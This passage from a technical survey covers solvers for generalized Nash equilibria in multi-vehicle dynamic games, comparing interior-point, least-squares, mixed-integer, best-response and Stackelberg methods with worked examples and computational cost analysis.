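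The solver adjusts $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ between rounds of Newton steps. A round succeeds if the residual of the relaxed system falls to $\tau$ within the step limit. The solver then reduces both parameters, by more if the round took few steps. After a failed round it increases both, so the next system is easier to solve. Fridovich-Keil gives no convergence theorem for this scheme. All players have the same multiplier on a shared constraint, so the solver looks for normalised equilibria.

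The design makes it easy to solve many versions of one game together, for instance with different starting positions of the cars. Each version has its own $\tau$ and $\epsilon$, and the solver drops any version that fails in several successive rounds and continues with the others. One further linear solve with the final Newton matrix gives the derivatives of the solution with respect to the game's parameters, which are useful for learning a driver's cost function from data. These derivatives are unreliable where a constraint binds with a zero multiplier, as in the pushing example at $b = \tfrac12$, where the solution $u = \min(b, \tfrac12)$ has a kink.

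For a related method, Dreves and colleagues do prove global convergence, meaning convergence that does not require a good starting point. They assume that each player's problem is convex, and they give each player its own multipliers. Let $s$ stack the players' stationarity residuals, and let $r$ stack the $2m$ quantities $C_j + w_j$ and $w_j\lambda_j$, where $m$ counts every player's constraints. The method keeps all entries of $r$ positive and reduces the potential function

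$$\psi = \zeta \log\big(\|s\|^2 + \|r\|^2\big) - \sum_{j=1}^{2m} \log r_j, \qquad \zeta > m.$$

The first term falls as the whole residual shrinks, and the second rises steeply if one entry of $r$ gets close to zero long before the rest. The method takes a modified Newton step toward equal positive values for the entries of $r$ instead of zero, and shortens the step until $\psi$ falls enough. If the Jacobian is invertible wherever $w$ and $\lambda$ are positive, every limit point of the iterates solves the joint conditions and is therefore a GNE.

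The Jacobian may be singular at the solution itself, which is what happens with shared constraints. In the road-sharing game with separate multipliers, its determinant is, up to a constant factor,

$$w^1 w^2 + \tfrac12\big(w^1\lambda^2 + w^2\lambda^1\big).$$

This is positive for all positive slacks and multipliers, and zero at every equilibrium, where both slacks are zero. The iterates also stay bounded in this game, so the method approaches the set of equilibria from any permitted starting point, although the theorem does not determine which split it finds. For general games, Dreves and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the Jacobian to be invertible, and one can check this condition directly if the costs are quadratic and the constraints linear. They also prove that the iterates stay bounded if, in addition, the constraint violation grows without limit far from the feasible set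 and each player can always reduce its binding and violated constraints together.

### NashOpt: least squares and mixed-integer programs

Bemporad (2026), in *NashOpt*, presents a Python library with two ways to solve the joint conditions. The first, for nonlinear games, uses an equation that holds exactly when complementary slackness does:

$$\sqrt{\lambda_j^2 + C_j^2} - \lambda_j + C_j = 0.$$

This is the Fischer–Burmeister equation. Its left side is zero when $\lambda_j = 4$ and $C_j = 0$, and also when $\lambda_j = 0$ and $C_j = -3$. It is $-2$ when $\lambda_j = 4$ and $C_j = -3$, where a slack constraint has a positive multiplier, and $4$ when $\lambda_j = 4$ and $C_j = 3$, where the constraint is violated.

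Replacing every complementarity condition in this way gives a system $R(z) = 0$ in all the choices and multipliers. NashOpt minimises $\tfrac12\|R(z)\|^2$ with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which computes each step from

$$(\nabla R^\top \nabla R + \nu I)\,\delta = -\nabla R^\top R.$$

The method accepts a step if it reduces the sum of squares. Otherwise, it increases $\nu$, which shortens the next step. For $\nu > 0$ the matrix on the left is always invertible, so the method can compute a step even when shared constraints produce duplicate rows. The user can keep separate multipliers or require common ones.

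The minimisation may stop where the sum of squares has zero gradient but is not zero, and such a point is not an equilibrium. Dreves and colleagues give small convex games in which this can happen. If the residual reaches zero, the point satisfies the KKT conditions, but NashOpt does not check whether these are enough for an equilibrium. Bemporad recommends solving each player's problem afterwards, with the other players' choices fixed at the computed values, and comparing the results.

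The second approach covers games with quadratic costs and linear constraints in which each player's problem is convex. It assigns a binary variable $\delta_j$ to each inequality, with $\delta_j = 1$ if the inequality binds, and requires

$$-C_j \le T(1 - \delta_j), \qquad \lambda^i_j \le T\delta_j \ \text{ for every player } i,$$

where $T$ is a large constant. If $\delta_j = 1$, there can be no room left under the constraint, and if $\delta_j = 0$, no player can have a positive multiplier on it. Bemporad's article prints the first condition with the sign of $C_j$ reversed, and in that form it has no effect. All the other conditions are linear, so the whole game becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software solves by a systematic search over the binary variables. Every solution is a GNE. If the search shows that the program has no solution, the game has no GNE whose slacks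 and multipliers stay below $T$.

After finding an equilibrium, NashOpt can look for another by excluding the active set that it has just found. Let $\bar\delta$ be the binary variables of the first solution. The extra condition

$$\sum_{j:\,\bar\delta_j = 1} \delta_j \;-\! \sum_{j:\,\bar\delta_j = 0} \delta_j \;\le\; \sum_j \bar\delta_j - 1$$

rules out $\bar\delta$ and no other combination. One can repeat this until no active set is left.

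Bemporad demonstrates the procedure on a game with three players, who choose two numbers each, and four shared constraints. Without constraints, the players would choose $(0,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-2,-2)$. The procedure finds three equilibria:

| Binding constraints | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.06, 2.76 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0, 0 | −0.34, −1.50 | −1.16, −0.74 |
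| 1, 2 and 4 | 0, 0 | −0.80, −0.83 | −0.28, −0.20 |

In the first equilibrium, players 2 and 3 get their preferred outcomes, and player 1 alone moves far enough to satisfy the constraint. In the other two equilibria, player 1 gets its preferred outcome and the others adjust. Player 1's multiplier in the first equilibrium is 27.6, so the program would miss it if $T$ were 20.

The list is incomplete. When Bemporad requires common multipliers, the program returns a normalised equilibrium in which player 1 chooses $(0.36, 0.04)$. Constraints 1 and 4 bind there, as in the second equilibrium of the table, so excluding that active set also excludes the normalised equilibrium. In the road-sharing game, the shared limit binds at every equilibrium, so the procedure would return one split of the road, exclude the only possible active set and stop, although infinitely many other splits are equilibria.

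A user can instead choose among the equilibria through the program's objective, for example by minimising total cost. A convex quadratic objective makes the program quadratic, and a piecewise linear one keeps it linear.

The number of binary variables is the main limitation for dynamic games, because each constraint needs one at every time step. Imposing the constraints on only part of the horizon reduces this number. In one of Bemporad's examples, three players control a linear system and re-solve the game at each step over a horizon of ten steps, with the constraints imposed only on the first three.

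The table summarises the five solvers.

| Solver | Main computation | Treatment of inequalities | Test for accepting a step | Convergence theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | one linear complementarity problem per iteration | pivots find the active set | occasional checks of progress | fast near an isolated, stable solution |
| ALGAMES | Newton steps, then multiplier and penalty updates | multiplier and penalty terms | residual must fall at every step | local for the Newton steps; limit points of a safeguarded variant satisfy the KKT conditions if the constraints are regular |
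| DG-SQP | one convex quadratic program per iteration | the quadratic program finds the active set | occasional checks of progress | linear near a solution if $L$ is nearly symmetric |
| MixedComplementarityProblems.jl | regularised Newton steps | positive slacks and relaxed products | slacks and multipliers must stay positive | none; global for the related potential-reduction method in some convex games |
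| NashOpt, nonlinear games | Levenberg–Marquardt steps | Fischer–Burmeister equations | sum of squares must fall | may stop at a point that is not a solution |
| NashOpt, linear-quadratic games | one mixed-integer program | one binary variable per inequality | none needed | finds a GNE or shows that none exists within the bound $T$ |

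## Nested optimisation through best responses

The solvers described so far work on every player's optimality conditions at once. Nested optimisation, the second approach, solves one player's problem at a time and never builds the joint system.

### The best-response map

Player $i$'s best responses to the rivals' plans $u^{-i}$ are the plans that cost it least among those it may choose:

$$\mathrm{BR}^i(u^{-i}) = \arg\min_{u^i \in\, \mathcal{U}^i(u^{-i})} J^i(u^i, u^{-i}).$$

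A player may have several best responses, for example when passing on the left and passing on the right have the same cost. The plans $u^*$ are a GNE exactly when $u^{i*} \in \mathrm{BR}^i(u^{-i*})$ for every player $i$, so a GNE is a fixed point of the best-response map.

Each evaluation of the best-response map requires solving a full trajectory optimisation with dynamics, control limits and collision constraints. This problem has only one player's cost, so its KKT matrix is symmetric and standard optimal-control software can solve it, usually by iterating. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that computes each response by solving a series of convex problems, in which linear approximations replace the curved track and the collision constraint. The planner runs this loop inside the best-response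 loop, and re-solving the game during the race adds a third.

Because each inner step minimises a cost instead of looking for a root, nested optimisation avoids some of the false solutions that a joint Newton solver accepts. In the earlier game where player 2's cost falls as it moves away from zero, the joint conditions have a root at player 2's worst choice. A best-response solver would correctly report a failure, because player 2's cost is unbounded below and the game has no equilibrium. If the inner solver finds only local minima, though, a fixed point is only a local equilibrium.

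### Responding in turn or all at once

Iterative best response (IBR) applies the map repeatedly. In the sequential form, also called Gauss–Seidel, each player responds to the latest plans. Writing $u^{i,t}$ for player $i$'s plan after round $t$, a round for two players is

$$u^{2,t+1} \in \mathrm{BR}^2(u^{1,t}), \qquad u^{1,t+1} \in \mathrm{BR}^1(u^{2,t+1}).$$

In the simultaneous (Jacobi) form, both players respond to the plans from the previous round, so the second formula uses $u^{2,t}$ instead. The inner solves in each round can therefore run in parallel.

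Simultaneous and sequential best responses can behave very differently. Suppose that three players each choose a number, and that player $i$'s best response is $2.2$ minus $0.6$ times the sum of the other two numbers. The equilibrium is $1$ for each. If all three start at zero and respond simultaneously, they go to $2.2$, then to $-0.44$, then to $2.73$, and each round takes them 20% further from the equilibrium than the last. They all correct the same error at once, so together they overcorrect. If they respond in turn, their numbers after three sweeps are $1.14$, $1.12$ and $0.84$, and they converge to the equilibrium. The players' costs make this a potential game, in which each response in turn lowers one common function, whereas simultaneous responses can raise it.

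According to *SGTP* (2026), IBR is the common way to solve multi-vehicle racing games, but solvers that compute each response by model predictive control converge unpredictably or depend on the initial guess. The paper's planner replaces the inner optimisation by sampling many control sequences in parallel on a graphics processor and keeping the feasible trajectory with the lowest objective value.

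### How fast the rounds converge

Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, use a one-step game that shows what governs the speed. Two players start at the same point on a line and choose velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ for one step of unit length. Player 1 wants to reach $1$ and player 2 wants to reach $-1$. Both dislike effort, and both want player 1 to end half a unit ahead, with a weight $w$ on this gap:

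$$
\begin{aligned}
J_1 &= \tfrac12 (v_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 v_1^2 + \tfrac12 w\,(v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12)^2,\\
J_2 &= \tfrac12 (v_2 + 1)^2 + \tfrac12 v_2^2 + \tfrac12 w\,(v_1 - v_2 - \tfrac12)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Setting each player's derivative to zero gives the best responses

$$v_1 = \tfrac12 + \frac{w}{2+w}\,v_2, \qquad v_2 = -\tfrac12 + \frac{w}{2+w}\,v_1.$$

For $w = 2$ the two lines cross at $v_1 = 1/3$ and $v_2 = -1/3$. Starting from $v_1 = 0$, player 2 responds with $-1/2$ and player 1 with $1/4$. The next two sweeps take player 1 to $0.3125$ and $0.3281$. Both responses have slope $w/(2+w)$, so a sweep multiplies the error by

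$$\left(\frac{w}{2+w}\right)^2,$$

which is $0.25$ at $w = 2$ and $0.996$ at $w = 1000$. Reducing the error to a ten-thousandth takes 7 sweeps in the first case and about 2,300 in the second.

The iteration slows down because a large weight makes the gap matter much more than the goals. With $w = 1000$ and player 1 at zero, player 2 again responds with $-1/2$. The gap is now exactly right, but the equilibrium is near $(0.25, -0.25)$, so both players need to move up by a quarter of a unit. If either moved that far alone, it would make the gap wrong, so player 1 moves by only $0.001$. The joint conditions are two linear equations, so one Newton step solves them for any $w$.

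Le Cleac'h and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they ran IBR on a game with linear dynamics, where only penalties for coming too close linked the players. Convergence was slow even though nothing else about the problem was difficult.

The horizon can have the same effect. In the pushing game, player 2 responds to any plan of player 1 by spreading its effort evenly. If the game lasts $N$ steps and player 1's pushes add up to $S^1$, player 2's add up to $\frac{N}{N+1}(1 - S^1)$, and player 1's response to $S^2$ adds up to $-\frac{N}{N+1}S^2$. A sweep therefore multiplies the error by $N^2/(N+1)^2$. This factor is $0.44$ for two steps and $0.91$ for 20, so reducing the error to a ten-thousandth takes 12 sweeps with two steps and 95 with 20. With more steps, a player can undo its rival's pushes for a smaller effort penalty, so it undoes more of them and leaves the rival more to correct in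 the next sweep.

### When the rounds diverge

In the separation game the sweeps are at worst slow. Opposed interests can make them diverge. Let player 1 be a chaser, who wants to move the same way as player 2, and let player 2 be an evader, who wants to move the opposite way to player 1:

$$J_1 = \tfrac12 v_1^2 - b\,v_1v_2, \qquad J_2 = \tfrac12 v_2^2 + b\,v_1v_2, \qquad b > 0.$$

The best responses are $v_1 = b\,v_2$ and $v_2 = -b\,v_1$, and the only pair that satisfies both is $(0,0)$. Each sweep multiplies $v_1$ by $-b^2$. The sweeps converge quickly for $b = 1/2$. For $b = 1$ they alternate between $v_1$ and $-v_1$, and for $b = 2$ they diverge, taking $v_1$ from $1$ to $-4$, $16$ and $-64$.

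Nothing is wrong with the game itself. Each player's problem is a simple parabola, and the equilibrium is unique for every $b$. The joint Jacobian is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -b \\ b & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

with determinant $1 + b^2$, so it is always invertible and one joint Newton step reaches $(0,0)$ from anywhere. The Newton step uses the off-diagonal entries, whereas IBR never uses them directly and discovers the coupling only through repeated responses.

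Limits on the controls stop the error from growing indefinitely but do not guarantee convergence. If both velocities must lie between $-1$ and $1$ and $b = 2$, the players' choices cycle through the four corners $(\pm1, \pm1)$ and never approach the equilibrium in the middle. Smaller steps can restore convergence. If both players respond simultaneously but move only a fraction $\theta$ of the way to their best response, the error shrinks when $\theta < 2/(1+b^2)$. For $b = 2$ this bound is $0.4$, and the best choice is $\theta = 0.2$, which reduces the error by about 11% per round.

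A general condition for convergence compares how strongly a player's own controls affect its cost with how strongly its rivals' plans affect it. Suppose that player $i$'s cost has curvature of at least $m_i$ in its own controls, and that changing player $j$'s plan by one unit changes the gradient $\nabla_{u^i} J^i$ by at most $\ell_{ij}$. Player $i$'s response then moves by at most $\ell_{ij}/m_i$ for each unit that player $j$ moves. If

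$$q = \max_i \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j \ne i} \ell_{ij} < 1,$$

the best-response map is a contraction. The game has exactly one equilibrium, and both forms of IBR converge to it from any starting point, with the largest error of any player shrinking by at least the factor $q$ per round. Fixed convex limits on each player's own controls do not affect this.

In the separation game $q = w/(2+w)$, which is always below 1, and in the chaser-evader game $q = b$. The condition $q < 1$ is sufficient but not necessary, since the sequential form converges in the three-player example even though $q = 1.2$. When responses are linear, IBR converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of the matrix that carries the errors from one round to the next have size below 1. With nonlinear dynamics and costs, passing this test at an equilibrium guarantees convergence only from nearby starting points.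 Le Cleac'h and colleagues call the conditions for guaranteed convergence extremely restrictive. For cars that interact closely, a bound like $q < 1$ over all possible plans would be hard to establish.

Planners often stop the iteration early. Spica and colleagues run a fixed number of rounds, chosen to fit the available computing time, and see this as a way to set how much a player allows for its rival's reactions. With no rounds, the method is ordinary optimal control against a guess at the rival's plan. In tests of a driving planner, *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that results were already very competitive after one round, so a planner can drive well without having found an equilibrium. Computing time grew linearly with the number of rounds.

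### Shared constraints

A shared constraint breaks the contraction condition because the rival's plan changes which choices a player can make as well as the player's cost. In the road-sharing game, player 1 wants one unit of road, player 2 wants half a unit, and only one unit is available. A player whose limit binds takes whatever the other leaves, so its response has slope $-1$ and errors need not shrink.

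The sequential form still stops after one sweep, but its stopping point depends on which player responds first. If player 1 responds first to an empty road, it takes the whole unit and player 2 gets nothing. If player 2 responds first, each takes half. A starting guess that is already a GNE never changes, so the equilibrium reached depends on both the order and the guess. The duplicate rows that made the joint Jacobian singular do not arise here, since each player's own problem contains the shared limit only once.

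The simultaneous form fails in this game because it cycles. Starting from an empty road, both players take what they want, which gives $(1, 1/2)$, a total claim of $1.5$ units. Each then responds to the other's excessive claim, which gives $(1/2, 0)$, and the next responses return them to $(1, 1/2)$. Two drivers who planned this way would alternate between a collision and an unnecessarily wide gap.

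Responding in turn also has a practical advantage when the players share a constraint. If a drone's rival has just chosen its plan to keep clear of the drone's previous plan, that previous plan is still feasible, so the drone's inner problem always has a feasible plan to start from. This argument fails when the players respond simultaneously. Spica and colleagues argue that each drone always has a feasible plan because it can stay where it is, but the rival's plan may pass through that spot.

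### The sensitivity term

In a drone race, each player wants to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, so its cost contains the rival's progress as well as its own. If the rival's plan is fixed, the rival's progress is a constant and drops out of the best response. The leader then treats the drone behind it as a moving obstacle and has no reason to block it, even though the leader's position limits what the rival can achieve because of the collision constraint.

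To restore this effect, Spica and colleagues add a term to each player's cost in IBR. Let $J^{j*}(u^i)$ be the lowest cost that player $j$ can achieve if player $i$ follows $u^i$. Player $i$ would like to make this high, so the method subtracts $\alpha J^{j*}(u^i)$ from its cost, with a weight $\alpha \ge 0$. Computing $J^{j*}$ exactly for every $u^i$ is too expensive, but the last inner solve already provides its slope. The multiplier $\lambda^j$ measures how much the rival would gain from more room, so when the players' costs depend only on their own plans, the slope is

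$$\frac{d J^{j*}}{d u^i} = \Big(\frac{\partial C}{\partial u^i}\Big)^{\!\top} \lambda^j.$$

Player $i$ then solves

$$\min_{u^i}\ J^i(u^i) - \alpha\,(\lambda^j)^\top \frac{\partial C}{\partial u^i}\, u^i \quad \text{subject to its usual constraints.}$$

If none of the rival's collision constraints binds, $\lambda^j = 0$ and the method is plain IBR. If one does bind, the new term rewards player $i$ for moving towards the rival's predicted position, as far as player $i$'s own collision constraint allows. Blocking emerges from the optimisation without being programmed, and $\alpha$ measures aggressiveness.

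Spica and colleagues state a theorem that if the rounds converge and both players have the same collision constraint, the result satisfies the first-order conditions of a Nash equilibrium. They do not prove that the rounds converge. To see why the theorem might hold, write the player's stationarity condition at a fixed point as

$$\nabla_{u^i} J^i + \Big(\frac{\partial C}{\partial u^i}\Big)^{\!\top}\!\big(\lambda^i - \alpha\lambda^j\big) = 0.$$

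This is the condition for a GNE of the original game with the multiplier $\lambda^i - \alpha\lambda^j$. Since a multiplier on an inequality must be nonnegative, the result also requires $\lambda^i \ge \alpha\lambda^j$ for both players. The proof uses this requirement and includes a suggestion to meet it by making $\alpha$ small, but the requirement is missing from the theorem.

The road-sharing game shows that the omission matters. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the split $(1/4, 3/4)$ is a fixed point, with multipliers $\lambda^1 = 5/3$ and $\lambda^2 = 1/3$. But it is not a GNE, because player 2 wants only half the road and would gain by giving some back. Player 2 keeps the extra quarter only to deny it to player 1. The corrected multiplier for player 2 is negative, $1/3 - 5/6 = -1/2$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the number of false fixed points but does not remove them all. With $\alpha = 0.1$, player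 1's share at a fixed point can still be as low as $0.444$, while in a GNE it is at least $1/2$. Similarly, a drone that gives up some of its own progress to obstruct its rival is not at an open-loop Nash equilibrium, because it could gain by flying straight while the rival's plan stayed the same.

The sensitivity term still improves racing. In a journal article with the same title, Spica, Cristofalo and colleagues (2020) raced the method against plain IBR on a simulated three-dimensional course, always starting the faster drone behind the slower one. When the slower drone used the sensitivity term and the faster one used plain IBR, the slower drone stayed ahead in about 60% of races. When the two swapped methods, it stayed ahead in fewer than 30%. Against a planner that expected its opponent to fly straight ahead at full speed, the slower drone with the term kept its lead in about 80% of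 races. The faster drone with the term won only about 30%, because it expected the other drone to block and swerved more than it needed to. In 19 runs with two real drones that both used the method, there was one overtaking manoeuvre.

These races show who wins but do not test whether the plans are equilibria. *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) later applied the method to cars with realistic steering, including a full-scale car racing a simulated one. *Game Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-robot Racing* (Wang, Spica and Schwager, 2020) extended it to several opponents. Each round requires one optimisation per player, and Zhu and Borrelli note that the method can converge slowly in practice.

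### Nash equilibrium and leader-follower problems

The word "nested" also describes leader-follower problems, in which one player's optimisation contains the other's as a constraint. Code for these problems is easy to confuse with code for a nested Nash computation, because both solve for the rival's response inside the player's own problem. They differ in how they take the derivative of the player's cost.

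In the separation game with $w = 2$, player 2's response is $v_2 = (v_1 - 1)/2$. Suppose that player 1 substitutes this into its own cost before minimising. The gap error becomes $v_1/2$, and the cost becomes

$$J_1 = \tfrac12(v_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12 v_1^2 + \tfrac14 v_1^2,$$

whose minimum is at $v_1 = 0.4$, with $v_2 = -0.3$. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with player 1 as the leader. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because if player 2 stayed at $-0.3$, player 1 would prefer $0.35$. Player 1's cost falls from $0.306$ at the Nash equilibrium to $0.300$, while player 2's rises from $0.306$ to $0.33$.

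The difference comes from the chain rule. After the substitution, the derivative of player 1's cost is

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dv_1} = \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial v_1} + \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial v_2}\,\frac{dv_2}{dv_1},$$

and a Nash equilibrium requires only the first term to be zero. The second term credits player 1 with the fact that player 2 will make way. At $w = 1000$ it changes the result almost completely. The Nash equilibrium is near $(0.250, -0.250)$, while the leader's solution is near $(0.499, -0.002)$, so player 1 does almost exactly as it likes and player 2 does all the adjusting.

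To compute a Nash equilibrium, a program must therefore treat $v_2$ as a constant when it differentiates player 1's cost, and impose $v_2 = (v_1-1)/2$ as a separate equation. Rabbani and colleagues warn that learning methods that differentiate through a response can return Stackelberg equilibria instead. Their method learns the response map from data and keeps the two conditions separate to avoid this.

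This also explains what the sensitivity term does. In a race, a leader who anticipates the rival's best response minimises exactly $J^i(u^i) - J^{j*}(u^i)$, the cost Spica and colleagues start from, with $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives plain IBR and Nash equilibria. Values in between mix the leader's reasoning with Nash reasoning, which is why large values of $\alpha$ lead away from the Nash equilibria.

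### Computing and testing leader-follower play

Leader-follower problems are harder to solve than Nash problems. In the linear-quadratic case with affine constraints, Mohapatra and Reddy reduced the Nash problem to solving a linear complementarity problem. Ghosh and Reddy (2026) treat the corresponding Stackelberg problem in *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints*. They assume that the follower always has a unique best response and replace the follower's problem with its KKT conditions, including the complementarity conditions. The leader then minimises its own cost over all solutions of that system. This problem is generally not convex, and the Stackelberg equilibria are its global minimisers, so a local minimum may not be an equilibrium.

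The solution with open-loop plans may also be uninteresting. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that if each car's cost depends only on its own trajectory, the leader ignores the collision constraint and leaves the follower to avoid the crash. Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, prevent this by making the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision, or both cars if they are side by side.

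Their study simulates two cars on a straight road, where driving close behind the other car raises a car's acceleration limit. Each car re-plans every 0.1 seconds over a one-second horizon and assumes one of four things. It may expect the other car to continue at constant velocity, assume a Nash equilibrium, or take itself to be the leader or the follower of a Stackelberg game. The cars do not have to agree, which gives 16 combinations. Cinar and Laine ran each combination from 2,000 random starting positions for up to 50 steps, stopping when a car left the road or the two collided. Averaged over the other car's four assumptions, the results were:

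| Assumption of the car | Steps before a violation | Mean running cost ($\times 10^{-3}$) |
|---|---|---|
| other car keeps its velocity | 39.4 | 2.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 38.3 | 0.9 |
| itself as leader | 28.9 | −8.4 |
| itself as follower | 42.1 | 8.9 |

A car that plans as the leader gains an advantage over its opponent, but the runs end sooner. When both cars planned as the leader, neither gained an advantage, and the runs lasted 21 steps on average, compared with 47.5 when both planned as the follower. The cost function rewards a car for being faster than its opponent and penalises effort and distance from the centre of the road. It has no penalty for crashing, so it overstates the benefit of leading if crashes matter.

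Cinar and Laine conclude that Nash planning is about as safe as assuming that the other car keeps its velocity. The averages support this, but two cars that both assumed constant velocity lasted 45.0 steps, against 39.8 for two cars that both planned for a Nash equilibrium, a gap well outside the 95% intervals. Both the Nash and the Stackelberg results depend on imperfect solvers. Cinar and Laine accepted any point that PATH returned as a Nash solution, without checking that it was a minimum for each car. The Stackelberg solver was sensitive to its starting point, so they started it from the Nash solution, tried the constant-velocity plan if that failed, and as a last resort let the cars coast for a step.

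## Size and conditioning of the joint system

A joint solver solves a linear system in all players' unknowns at each iteration. The system's size determines how long an iteration takes, and its conditioning affects how accurate the step is.

### Counting the unknowns

Let $n$ be the number of states and $m$ the number of controls of all players together. Over $N$ steps there are $Nn$ states and $Nm$ controls. Each of the $M$ players also has its own costate for every state, which adds $NMn$, so the total before any inequality constraints is

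$$N(n + m + Mn).$$

In the two-step pushing game, this gives the ten unknowns $2(1 + 2 + 2)$. Three cars, each with four states (two position coordinates, heading and speed) and two controls, have $n = 12$ and $m = 6$, so 19 steps give 1,026 unknowns. One car planning alone over the same steps has 190. If each player keeps costates only for its own car's motion, the count for three cars falls to 570, three times the count for one. The 456 costates this removes do not affect the solution.

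The count grows quadratically with the number of cars when there are costates for every car, and linearly with private dynamics. The table shows both counts for 20 steps, the horizon of the merging and intersection tests in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*. It also shows the number of collision constraints in those tests.

| Cars | Unknowns, costates for all cars | Unknowns, private dynamics | Collision inequalities |
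|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 560 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,080 | 600 | 240 |
| 4 | 1,760 | 800 | 480 |
| 8 | 6,080 | 1,600 | 2,240 |

Each pair of cars needs a distance constraint at every step, and there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. The tests represent each car by two circles, so each pair has four distances.

The solver determines how many of these inequalities enter the linear system. An active-set method includes only those that currently bind, which are few unless the cars are close together. An interior-point method that keeps slacks as unknowns gives every inequality a multiplier and a slack, whether or not it binds. In the tests above, these multipliers and slacks would outnumber all the other unknowns with four or more cars. The lane-change game that Fridovich-Keil solves has only two cars, but about 2,000 unknowns for 30 steps and 3,500 for 50. That is nearly 70 per step, whereas two cars like those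 in the table need 20 per step before counting inequalities.

### The cost of one iteration

The work in a dense factorisation scales with the cube of the number of unknowns, while the back-substitution scheme of Le Cleac'h and colleagues takes work of order $N(n+m)^3$. This is $O(NM^3)$ because $n$ and $m$ are proportional to the number of cars, $M$. A sweep of iterative best response solves $M$ problems whose size does not depend on $M$, so they give its complexity as $O(NM)$. The ratio of the two orders is $M^2$, which is 9 for three cars and 64 for eight.

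The cubic growth in $M$ depends on private dynamics. The Riccati-type recursion described earlier updates one $n \times n$ matrix for each player, so if every player keeps costates for every car, the total work per step grows as $M^4$. If each player keeps only the rows for its own car, the work falls to order $M^3$.

These figures also exclude the number of iterations. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that near a solution, the number of Newton steps does not depend on the size of the problem. The number of best-response sweeps depends on how strongly the players interact, and the separation game with $w = 1000$ needed about 2,300. Each inner solve may also take several Newton steps. On a test game in which collision penalties linked the players, the joint solver was faster overall, although each of its iterations took more computation.

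### What sparsity saves

Factorisation eliminates the unknowns one at a time. Eliminating one links all the others in the same equations, which creates new nonzero entries called fill-in. If the solver works through the time steps in order, the fill-in stays between neighbouring steps. For three cars with private dynamics over 19 steps, the work is then of order $19 \times 30^3 \approx 5 \times 10^5$, compared with $570^3 \approx 2 \times 10^8$ for a dense matrix. Over $N$ steps, working in this order reduces the work by a factor of $N^2$, up to a constant.

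The time structure does not reduce the extra computation needed for each added car. Binding collision constraints link cars within the same time step, so the blocks themselves fill in. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* concludes that this fill-in and the quadratic growth of the constraints limit a single joint solve to a moderate number of closely interacting vehicles. A large swarm would need a model in which each robot interacts only with its neighbours, or a distributed method.

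The positions of the nonzero entries stay the same from one Newton step to the next, so a solver can choose the elimination order once and reuse it. In Fridovich-Keil's tests, the sparse solver KLU, which does this, was four to six times faster than UMFPACK, another standard sparse solver, and the interior-point method succeeded equally often with both.

Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *PDO-Split*, avoid factorising the asymmetric matrix at all. They split the joint Jacobian into its symmetric part $S$ and the antisymmetric remainder $A$, factorise only $S$, and repeat

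$$S\,\delta^{(j+1)} = -F - A\,\delta^{(j)}$$

until the step $\delta$ settles. A symmetric factorisation takes about half the work of a general one, and each further pass needs only cheap triangular solves. The passes converge to the exact Newton step if all eigenvalues of $S^{-1}A$ have size below 1. For the two walkers, each pass changes the error by the same factor as a full DG-SQP step, so the passes converge for $c = 1/2$ and diverge for $c = -2$. But DG-SQP takes the symmetric step itself, while the repeated passes put the asymmetric part back and preserve Newton's fast final convergence.

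In the driving tests of Zhang and colleagues, the measure of asymmetry averaged $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for merging and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for racing, so one or two passes were nearly exact. Such small values are expected in games of this kind, because the joint matrix is exactly symmetric when each car's dynamics and cost involve only its own trajectory and all cars have the same collision multipliers. The tests therefore show little about how the method would perform in a game with strongly opposed costs.

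### What eliminating the states gives up

Eliminating the states reduces the 570 unknowns of the three cars to 114 controls but makes the matrix dense. Counting only the leading terms, the work of factorising it is $(6N)^3$, compared with $N \times 30^3$ for the sparse version, and the two are equal at about 11 steps. The dense matrix needs about five times the work at 25 steps, the longest horizon that Zhu and Borrelli test with this formulation, and 20 times at 50 steps. For short horizons, the smaller system needs little extra work and no initial costates.

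The larger loss from eliminating the states may be in robustness. Zhang and colleagues state that keeping the states generally gives greater numerical robustness and faster convergence. One reason is that each early control then affects later states only through a chain of separate equations, which helps when the dynamics are unstable.

### When a GPU helps

Fridovich-Keil compared a graphics processor (GPU) with a 16-core desktop processor (CPU) on batches of 1,024 lane-change games with different starting positions. The GPU was slower at every horizon tested. At 30 steps and about 2,000 unknowns per game, the GPU took 8.0 seconds and the CPU took 4.1. At 50 steps and about 3,500 unknowns per game, the GPU took 16.3 seconds and the CPU took 12.7.

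For a single Newton step on the whole batch, the GPU became faster than the CPU at about 2,500 unknowns per game and was 1.4 times faster at 4,900. But games converge at different times, and the CPU skips the finished ones, whereas the GPU software factorises the entire batch at every step. At 3,500 unknowns, the GPU was 1.3 times faster with all 1,024 games running but eight times slower once only 32 remained. The GPU was also faster on dense quadratic programs, by a factor of about three for the largest ones.

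With four threads, the solver completed 3.4 times as many games per second as with one, and further threads added almost nothing. The long-horizon timings need some caution because the share of solved games fell from 92% at 30 steps to 57% at 50, so part of the measured time went into games that the solver never finished. Faster linear algebra would therefore not have been enough.

### Coupling and the condition number

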